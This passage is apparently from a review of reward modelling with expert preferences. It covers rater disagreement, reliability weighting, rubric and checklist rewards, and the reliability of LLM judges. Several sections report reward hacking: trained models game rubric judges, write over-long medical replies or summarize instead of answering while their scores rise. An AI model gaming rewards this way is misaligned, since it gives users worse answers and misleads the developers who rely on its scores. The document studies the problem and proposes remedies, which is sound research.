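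| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Spread of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on highly agreed pairs did best on factual consistency, but did worse on coherence and relevance than the model trained on a deliberate spread of agreement levels. Training only on agreed pairs may therefore produce a reward model that detects plain errors but misses subtler qualities. The evidence for this is thin, because large differences can evidently arise by chance. The correlation for factual consistency was 0.69 for the model trained on a random sample and 0.35 for the one trained on the deliberate spread, even though the two samples had much the same mix of agreement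 levels.

Gooding and Mansoor argue that how much people agree depends mainly on how much two summaries differ in quality. On their view, people split 11 to 11 because both summaries are about equally good, so a label for such a pair is close to random. But people can also split evenly over two very different answers that each side feels strongly about, and those pairs cause a different problem.

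### Confident scores for disputed answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets that kept each rater's verdict. MultiPref has four verdicts on each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, has three to five on each of about 12,000. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

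The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why the raters disagreed. They attribute over 75% of the disagreements at least partly to factors such as length, format or an unclear request. Length played a role in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors played a role in only 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with one another about them (kappas just under 0.6).

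They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, once on majority labels and once on every rater's label. A reward model that registered disputes would score the two responses in a disputed pair closer together than those in an agreed pair. If one strongly disputed pair and one agreed pair are picked at random, the disputed pair would have the smaller gap 50% of the time by chance. With majority labels, it had the smaller gap 46% of the time in MultiPref and 48% in HelpSteer2. With every rater's label, the figures were 44% and 49%. Two large published reward models also did no better than chance on MultiPref, at 40% and 49%.

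Training on every rater's label made the model less confident on all pairs, but didn't make it single out the disputed ones. This is surprising, because votes of two against two should push the scores of both answers together. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the average probability the model gave to the answer it scored higher fell from 0.79 with majority labels to 0.67 with all labels.

A likely reason is that a reward model learns from features shared by many answers. If raters usually prefer longer answers, the model will score a long answer well above a short one, even when half the raters found the long one tedious. Strongly disputed pairs also tend to contain very different answers, such as one that complies with a request and one that refuses, and that difference alone can produce a large gap in scores.

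This matters more than a few points of accuracy because the next stage of training uses the size of the gap between the replies' scores. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists prefer a reply that recommends a therapist, and 40% prefer one that reminds the user it comes from an AI. A reward model that reproduced this split would give the first reply a lead of 0.41 points. One that treated the pair like the agreed pairs, with a 0.79 probability that the first reply is preferred, would give it a lead of 1.32. Under the idealised tuning formula given earlier, with β set to 3 and both replies equally frequent at the start, a lead of 0.41 would make the chatbot write the first reply 3.4 times as often as the second. A lead of 1.32 would make it 53 times as often, so users would almost never see the reply that 40% of psychiatrists preferred.

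Accuracy can't reveal this because it depends only on which answer scored higher, and both reward models in the example rank the replies the same way. Automated tests of the finished chatbot may miss it too. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge named a winner in 76% of the strongly disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of the agreed ones.

They recommend reward models that predict the spread of opinion as well as the average. In the same test with one disputed and one agreed pair, their versions picked out the disputed pair 58% to 65% of the time, which is an improvement but still far from dependable. Their accuracy was about the same as that of ordinary reward models.

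### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Another approach gives disputed pairs less influence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, which builds on Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 technique for estimating how reliable raters are without an answer key.

The method first turns each rater's verdict into a vote for answer A, answer B or a tie. It assumes that every pair of answers has one true preference, which nobody can observe. Each rater has a table of probabilities, such as the probability of voting for B when the truth is A. The computer uses the current tables to estimate the probability of each possible truth for every pair, uses those estimates to update the tables, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. A rater's reliability is the probability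 of giving the true verdict, averaged over the three possible truths.

The most probable truth then becomes the pair's label, and pairs whose most probable truth is a tie drop out. Each remaining pair gets a weight:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

weight = (1 + tanh(1 − H)) / 2

Here p is A's share of the votes, with ties left out and each vote counted in proportion to the rater's reliability. H is 0 when the votes are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. Tanh rises from 0 at 0 to 0.76 at 1. During training, the developer multiplies each pair's loss by the pair's weight.

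With four equally reliable raters, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous vote, 0.59 for three against one and 0.50 for two against two. An evenly split pair that stays in the data therefore counts 57% as much as a unanimous one, although Huang and colleagues call the weight of contentious pairs "minimal". In one of their examples, four raters split evenly over two lists of ways to keep food warm, and the method labeled the first list the winner.

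Huang and colleagues tested the method with two datasets, two language models and three training algorithms. Of 36 benchmark results, 32 improved and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. They also tested each half of the method separately. The table shows win rates for Llama 3 8B, trained on MultiPref with DPO, against older GPT-4 models:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
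|---|---|---|
| Simple vote, equal weights | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Only the new weights | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Only the estimated labels | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The weights alone produced almost no gain. Most of the gain came from the new labels, which raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% of pairs and so removed many more pairs from training. Training took 19% less time, which is what one would expect from 19% fewer pairs, though Huang and colleagues credit the method. They didn't check whether a simpler rule, such as dropping every pair on which raters split evenly, would work as well. Their comparison filter used raters' stated confidence and removed only 4% of the votes.

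The results on HelpSteer2 also suggest that identifying reliable people is not the method's main benefit. The method helped even though that dataset doesn't record who gave which verdict. The researchers treated everyone who came first in a list of verdicts as one rater, everyone who came second as another, and so on.

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates raters' reliability while the language model is training, using the probabilities the model itself gives to their choices. If the model gives a rater's choice a probability of only 10% and the rater's reliability is 0.8, the label has a 31% chance of being correct under the method's formula. Training then pushes the model mostly toward the answer the rater rejected. On MultiPref, the method raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail if the starting model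 is badly misaligned. The same risk arises whenever an expert has knowledge the model lacks, and developers usually hire experts for that knowledge.

### What happens to a well-founded minority view

Suppose four psychiatrists, three who think like A and one who thinks like C, label the same pairs of answers. All four agree on 70% of the pairs. On the other 30%, C prefers the answer with a reminder that it comes from an AI, and the others prefer the one that suggests a therapist. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization would treat the majority's preference as the truth and C's labels as often wrong.

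With C's reliability set at 0.70 and everyone else's at 0.95, the weight of the disputed pairs would rise from 0.59 to 0.64. Training pushes harder toward the view of the other three as C appears less reliable. C's votes would also count for less on unrelated pairs, including one where only C noticed a dangerous dose.

A lower weight doesn't make the trained model less certain about a disputed pair either. For a single pair, the loss is smallest when the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 1. Multiplying the loss by 0.59 doesn't change that minimum and only slows the model's movement toward it. If the developer trained on all four votes instead, the loss for a three-to-one split would be smallest at a probability of 0.75. Zhang and colleagues' results show that reward models don't reach this ideal in practice, but at least the training data would still contain C's view.

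A lone dissenter can sometimes override the majority. In a simplified version without ties, one rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs three who are each right 65% of the time. But the 90% has to be estimated from how well the rater's other votes fit the pattern in everyone's votes. A specialist who usually agrees with colleagues could therefore prevail on a rare point, but one who consistently applies a different standard could not.

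Huang and colleagues fairly describe the "true" preference as a statistical summary that need not be the one correct answer, but the calculation still treats every departure from it as a rater's error. A developer wants this when the dissenter is careless, but if the dissenter is the only rater who has read the new dosing guideline, the method trains the model on the old one. The votes alone can't distinguish these cases, so a developer would need to check some disputed answers against a source or ask the dissenter for a reason.

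Tests on simulated control tasks suggest the same. *PrefMoE* (2026) increased the number of simulated raters with different preferences while holding the number of labels constant. A method designed to filter out corrupted labels performed noticeably worse as raters were added, because their labels reflected different preferences rather than corruption.

### Tests with expert labels

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four labels on each MultiPref pair come from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Both reliability-weighting methods pooled the two groups' labels, so their results don't show how expert labels alone would have performed.

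The closest test used expert labels of moderate reliability. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long AI-written research reports. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.43 overall and ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation. The researchers had deliberately kept pairs of reports that were similar in quality, which makes agreement harder.

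Expert labels with a kappa of 0.43 were useful for training a model that writes a rubric for each question. After the model was trained on the majority labels, scores based on its rubrics matched the experts' majority on 65.7% of new pairs, compared with 60.8% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without such training. A research agent trained with the model's rubrics scored 49.3 on a benchmark, compared with 43.4 when trained with GPT-5's rubrics.

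The 71.4% that Lv and colleagues call a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels is too low, because the majority vote of three experts is more predictable than one expert's label. If the experts' disagreements were independent random errors, a model that always picked the better report would match the majority about 92% of the time. The real limit is probably below 92%, since some pairs may have no better report, but some of the remaining errors could still come from the model.

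Expert labels can be much less reliable than this. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts chose between AI answers based on different principles of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), and their agreement was near chance (kappa near zero) for every model tested. Agreement was high in *PRMB* (2026), where three licensed CBT practitioners compared real counsellors' replies with AI-written ones and were unanimous on 84% of 200 pairs. Experts evidently find it much harder to rank two skilled replies that take different approaches than to rank a counsellor's reply against a weaker imitation.

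No published study appears to have compared a reward model trained on expert preferences measured to be unreliable with the same model trained on cleaner labels. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a similar comparison for factual answers. Two identical language models were trained on the same clinical questions, one with the original answer key and one with a recomputed key. On 50 questions that physicians had answered, the model trained on the recomputed key was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the other. Bad labels can therefore make a medical model much less accurate, but the correct answers here could be recomputed, which is not possible for a preference, such as one between a referral and a reminder.

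### Why there is no single cut-off

The level of agreement at which labels become useless varies. If errors are random, labels with any agreement above chance can help a developer who has enough of them. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, losses grew quickly once more than 40% of labels were wrong, which corresponds to agreement below about 52%. That figure applies to their models and dataset sizes. With 470 expert comparisons instead of many thousands, labels could become too weak to use at a much higher level of agreement.

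Stable differences between experts don't have even this kind of limit. As with replies X, Y and Z, more labels would only increase the reward model's confidence in a ranking that many of the experts reject.

Agreement also depends on the pairs being compared as much as on the people judging them. In the 2020 project, agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labeler and on how similar the summaries were. Measuring agreement precisely takes many pairs when it is near chance, where the exact figure matters most. If two experts both judge 200 pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, too wide to tell 52% from 58%. Narrowing it to three points takes about 1,000 pairs, more than twice the number of expert comparisons used to train AMIE.

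## Training on rubrics, marked errors and separate expert views

When a developer pools the labels of psychiatrists A and C, their disagreement affects the reward model, but nothing records what they disagreed about. More labels of the same type don't help, so some researchers collect different data. They replace the overall verdict with a list of criteria or marks on particular errors, or they keep the verdicts and also record who gave each one.

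### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions without any preference labels. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, labelling each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The small model then wrote 16 answers. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the rubric's total weight. Training raised the probability of answers with above-average rewards and lowered that of the others.

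The following example uses their weights, with invented criteria for the patient who has a sudden violent headache:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to go to an emergency department now (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why a sudden headache can be dangerous (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Asks about fever and a stiff neck (optional) | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
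| Doesn't suggest waiting for the pain to pass (pitfall) | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

The two answers receive equal rewards, although only answer 1 includes the advice to go to hospital. The points answer 2 earns for an explanation and a question offset the points it loses for omitting that advice.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the sum, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This version did better overall. The table shows how models trained on different kinds of single score did on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

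| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics raised the score by up to 12 points, but showing the judge a reference answer instead raised it by almost eight. The physicians' rubrics worked no better than the ones a model wrote from reference answers. Knowing what a good answer contains seems to have mattered more than who wrote the rubric.

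HealthBench uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy rubrics as this judge applies them. This objection applies less to GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where training with rubrics improved accuracy by up to 7% in relative terms over training on the judge's unaided scores.

### Checklists against reward models

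In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned 130,000 user instructions into checklists. For each instruction, a large model read several answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and rated the importance of each item from 0 to 100. It then scored pairs of new answers on every item. Where code could check an item, such as whether a text contains three commas, the researchers averaged the code's result with the model's score. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, labelled the answer with the higher average score, weighted by importance, as preferred, and trained a model on these pairs with DPO.

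They compared the result with the same training on labels from Skywork, a leading reward model. The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two measure general chat:

| Test | Before training | Checklists | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
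| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

Checklists were the only method that improved every result, but the paper's title overstates their advantage. On AlpacaEval, the reward model's gain was about four times as large as the checklists' gain. This is roughly as expected, because a checklist captures what the user explicitly asked for, and people judging a chat also respond to qualities that nobody requested. The study doesn't show how checklists compare with expert labels, because a language model wrote and applied the checklists.

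In early experiments, the trained model sometimes summarized what an answer would contain instead of giving the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues then added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly and stay on topic.

Rubrics can also supplement programs that check answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, describes a project that used answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone.

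### Higher scores, worse answers

A model can raise its rubric score without improving its answers because the judge makes mistakes or the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by training the same model with a weak judge and with a strong one, and having three leading models from different companies check the judges' verdicts.

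Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With the weak judge on medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% later. For instance, the judge would credit an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. With the strong judge, the share rejected by all three stayed between 15% and 21%.

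Training with the strong judge didn't solve the second problem. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise faults or require the judge to verify a claim carried 8.6%. Listing what an answer about ibuprofen should mention is much easier than listing every false or irrelevant thing it might say. After training, the answers were longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

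No human expert compared the answers, so the evidence that they got worse comes from judgments by the same kind of model that had applied the rubric. But LLM judges often favor long answers, so these judges' preference for the shorter ones is stronger evidence of a decline.

### What adding up the criteria does

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to summing rubric scores. After the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On the consensus criteria, which physicians had approved and the researchers had kept out of training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to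 see a doctor not be buried in text.

The researchers could see this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A model that drops the key advice and adds a medical term therefore gets a higher reward.

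Their remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if an answer meets the whole group. In the headache example, the first and last criteria could form one group with a weight of 1.9, and the other two a group with a weight of 1.0. Answer 1 would then score 0.66 and answer 2 would score 0.34. The table shows what happened when they changed how the medical criteria were combined, and what happened when they only shortened the answers:

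| Reward | Consensus criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups that also name disqualifying faults | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score with the whole rubric in view | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, and shortening recovered almost none of it. Every trained version still did much worse on the consensus criteria than the untrained model, partly because the reward adds up the groups. The effect of training on summed criteria also depends on the task. In creative and other writing, it raised the held-out score by 16 points. An LLM judge produced all these scores, so they measure only indirectly what physicians would think.

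The last row agrees with Gunjal and colleagues, who also got better results from one overall score than from a sum. It resembles Yang and colleagues' suggestion, after studying lawyers, that experts use a rubric to inform a comparison. But an overall score no longer shows how the judge weighed the criteria, which was one reason for having a rubric.

Other repairs change the rubric before or during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. It also has a stronger judge from a different model family grade the answers every 20 steps, and treats a widening gap between the two judges' grades as a sign of gaming. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria and weights in response to the model's errors but preserves what the original rubric was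 meant to require. These methods make a rubric harder to exploit, but they don't help a developer decide whether psychiatrist A or psychiatrist C should have written it.

### Rewards from marked errors

A developer can have people mark what is wrong with an answer instead of listing what it should contain. An early example is DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how raters chose a topic and tried to get Sparrow to break one specific rule, such as not making assumptions about the user. Each conversation gave the researchers a label for that rule rather than for overall quality.

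Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, also recorded where each error was. Crowdworkers read answers to factual questions alongside source passages. They marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases and false or unverifiable sentences, and noted whether the answer as a whole left something out. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three kinds of error and added the rewards with adjustable weights.

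In one of their illustrations, a model answers a question about boiling water at high altitude with a false sentence followed by a true one. The factual reward is −0.5 after the first sentence and +0.5 after the second. A conventional reward model gives the whole answer −0.35, without indicating which sentence to change.

Wu and colleagues tested the value of this extra detail on toxic language, using an automatic toxicity detector as the reward. One version scored each finished text, while the other scored each sentence by how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with sentence scores, which also kept the text more fluent. On the factual questions, the separate error rewards did better on all three kinds of error than training on preferences did.

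The workers agreed more on each kind of error than on which of two answers was better, and both tasks took about six minutes per question. But they often disagreed about where an error began and ended, so the researchers trained on whole sentences or clauses. These crowdworkers had the relevant passages in front of them, which the German flashcard study suggested makes agreement easier. Physicians marking errors from memory would probably agree less.

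A model trained on error marks can also improve its reward by becoming vague, because an answer that says almost nothing contains almost no errors. The reward for completeness is meant to prevent this, but someone then has to decide how many omissions are as bad as one false statement.

### Legal answers ranked in a fixed order

A fixed order of priorities avoids setting such an exchange rate. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used such an order to make preference labels for legal answers. They had four language models answer 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using ten passages supplied with each question. In half of the cases, they had removed the passage that contained the answer. An LLM judge then labelled all 2,400 answers.

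If the passages contain the answer, a model that tries to answer beats one that declines. If both try, the answer more faithful to the passages wins. Correctness decides only if they are equally faithful, and completeness only if they are also equally correct. If the passages don't contain the answer, a model that declines beats one that answers, and no other criteria apply.

Under this rule, thoroughness can't make up for an invented claim, although it could with a weighted sum. But the order also means that an answer with the right conclusion and one unsupported side remark loses to an answer that stays within the passages and gets the law wrong. A practising lawyer might well reverse that label. DSM-III's ranking of disorders had the same drawback.

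Training on these labels at first raised the share of test pairs in which Ministral-8B picked the better answer only from 59.3% to 61.9%. The refusals were about 11 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with around 100 for the answers they were paired with, so the difference in length could have obscured all other differences. After the researchers rewrote answers to even out the lengths, accuracy reached 81.8%, and adding general, non-legal pairs raised it to 84.9%. A model trained on both kinds of pairs also improved from 54.2% to 70.4% on questions about US housing law. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether such a reward model would make a legal chatbot write better answers.

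### Why agreement among LLM judges is weaker evidence

Franzone and colleagues checked their labels by having three other LLM judges annotate the same answers. When they rebuilt the 1,220 preference pairs from the new annotations, 1,119 (91.7%) kept their direction and only 15 (1.2%) reversed. The rest presumably became ties.

These figures look better than they are, because 957 of the pairs depended only on whether a model had answered or declined, which anyone can judge. Of those pairs, 99.8% kept their direction, compared with about 164 (62%) of the 263 pairs that depended on faithfulness, correctness or completeness. On faithfulness, which the rule considers first, the four judges had a kappa of only 0.379. This is partly due to the kappa paradox, in which kappa can be low despite high agreement when most items fall into one category. Here, 86% of the answers were fully supported.

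Even perfect agreement would be weaker evidence from LLM judges than from lawyers. Agreement shows that labels are correct only to the extent that the raters' errors are independent. If two lawyers each misjudge 10% of answers independently, they are both wrong about only 1% of them, so most of their mistakes show up as disagreements. Two language models that misjudge the same 10% would agree on every answer, so comparing their labels would reveal none of the mistakes.

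Language models have good reason to make the same mistakes, because they learn from much the same text and, in this study, worked with the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues provide some evidence of shared weaknesses. Their weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the errors fell into the same types in nearly the same proportions. (Both judges came from OpenAI, which may have made them more alike than judges from different companies.)

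Experts share errors too, as the physicians with the outdated dose did. But lawyers can draw on cases and statutes that are not in the passages, and a legal reward model is supposed to reproduce their judgment. They could also question the rule's order of priorities. Swapping one LLM judge for another keeps that order the same, so it tests only how the judges filled in the labels. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among LLM judges doesn't replace validation by legal experts.

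People do seem to disagree more. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate set of 1,331 legal pairs for which legal annotators wrote the rubrics. A model scored the answers, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear gap in score that a human annotator had confirmed. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. The questions differ from those of Franzone and colleagues, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 16% disagreement excluding ties, on pairs selected for clarity, is much higher than their 1.2%.

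### Keeping track of who holds which view

Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers preserve expert disagreement and learn from it instead of averaging it away. One way to do this is jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for detecting toxic comments. A model learns from individual labels and information about the annotators to predict how each annotator would judge a new comment. The user then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as the share of women. The system selects jurors to match, predicts their verdicts and combines them. In a field test, the juries practitioners specified changed 14% of the classifier's verdicts.

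A developer could specify a jury of 12 psychiatrists, with eight who think like A and four who think like C. The answer that recommends a therapist would then beat the answer with the AI reminder by eight votes to four. If the proportions were reversed, it would lose. The developer has to state the proportions, whereas in an ordinary dataset they depend on who was available for hire.

The jurors' views are only predictions, however, and these are inaccurate for anyone who has labelled few answers. A juror's job title or background may also be a poor guide to their views on disclaimers.

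A reward model can instead predict the distribution of expert ratings for each answer. Suppose every expert would give answer P a 3 out of 5, while half would give answer Q a 5 and the other half a 1. Both answers average 3, but their distributions differ. The developer still needs a rule for turning each distribution into a reward. A rule based on the lowest ratings favors P, while one that counts ratings of 4 or higher favors Q.

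Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the cautious rule, scoring replies by the lower end of the predicted distribution, on data that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. This made the reward model less likely to prefer a harmful reply when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning one written to get around a model's safety training. But caution is not always right, because if half the experts reject any advice that isn't a referral, the rule lets them overrule the other half. The distribution also doesn't show whether a split comes from different principles or from careless rating. Predicting disagreement is difficult too, and the models that Zhang and colleagues trained to do it often failed to detect disagreement.

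### Declaring an outlook first

Experts could state their outlook before they rate anything, which would help separate principled disagreements from careless ratings. Psychiatrists, for example, might say whether every reply must disclose that it comes from an AI, or whether a safe but cold reply counts as a failure. The developer would attach these answers to each expert's labels and give those answers to the reward model as an extra input. This would supply some of the hidden context described earlier, so the Bradley–Terry formula would only have to hold among experts who share an outlook.

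The order matters because an outlook declared before scoring is a prediction that can turn out to be wrong, unlike the reasons that Jafari and colleagues collected afterward. Suppose psychiatrists who declared the same outlook disagree on 25% of pairs, and those who declared different outlooks disagree on 40%. The outlook would then account for about 15 percentage points of disagreement, and the other 25 would need a different explanation. If both rates were 40%, the declared outlooks would be useless for training.

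An expert's declared outlook may well explain the dispute about boundaries but not the one about correctness. Dividing the data by outlook also leaves fewer comparisons for each one. If AMIE's 470 expert comparisons were split evenly among three outlooks, each would have only about 157.

### Who chooses the governing view

A reward model can keep several expert views separate, but the chatbot has to send one reply, so someone must decide which view governs it. If nobody decides openly, the developer does so by choosing the makeup of the jury or the rule that turns a distribution into a reward.

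Users could choose which expert view the chatbot follows, and this seems reasonable for matters of tone. It works less well when the problem they need help with affects their choice. Someone who drinks heavily may prefer the view that brings up treatment least, and nobody should have to pick a clinical philosophy while in crisis. A clinic that offers the chatbot to its patients is better placed to choose, since it knows whom it treats and is responsible for their care. A general chatbot has no clinic behind it, so the developer has to set a default, preferably after consulting a professional body and not just the experts it hired.

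Some disagreements, such as one about the current dose of a drug, shouldn't be settled by a vote or presented as a choice of views, because keeping both views would preserve an error.

Keeping expert views separate can also show that a developer doesn't have to choose between them. With the points used earlier for psychiatrists A and C, a reply that recommends a therapist and says it comes from an AI gets 2 points from A and 5 from C, the highest possible score from each. A developer could search for such replies by using the lowest score from any outlook as the reward. But training a model to include something for every expert creates the same pressure towards length that produced 10,000 characters about a baby's fever, unless at least one outlook penalises length.

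### Does a rubric settle disagreement or hide it?

Critics of rubrics can object that experts who agree on every criterion may have lost their real argument before they started, when someone else chose the criteria and weights. Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026), in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, trained a model to rate therapeutic replies, using a reward that combines seven scores from 1 to 5. Empathy has a weight of 0.25, safety 0.20, helpfulness 0.15, and the other four 0.10 each. Take two replies that differ only in safety and empathy:

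| | Safety (0.20) | Empathy (0.25) | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Reply 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.85 |

The warmer, less safe reply wins. Psychiatrist A, who puts safety first, would presumably object, even if A agreed with all four scores.

The reply to this criticism is that A can object because Rahman and colleagues published the weights. A can point to the 0.25 and the 0.20, show which replies score higher because of them, and ask for a change. If the same priority had come in through hundreds of preference labels, A would have nothing specific to dispute. Lawyers can challenge the fixed order in the legal study in the same way, because any of them can read that faithfulness comes before correctness.

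That reply is convincing for seven weights or a four-step rule, but less so for the medical training data of Gunjal and colleagues, which contain about 155,000 criteria that a language model wrote for some 20,000 questions. The criteria are open to inspection, but nobody will read them all, and a disputed assumption could recur in thousands of them. The reply also fails when a judge reads the rubric and gives one overall score, because the weights that matter are then internal to the judge. To let experts contest a rubric, a developer would have to pull out the few choices that recur, such as whether a missing AI reminder is a fault and how serious it is, and ask the experts about them directly.
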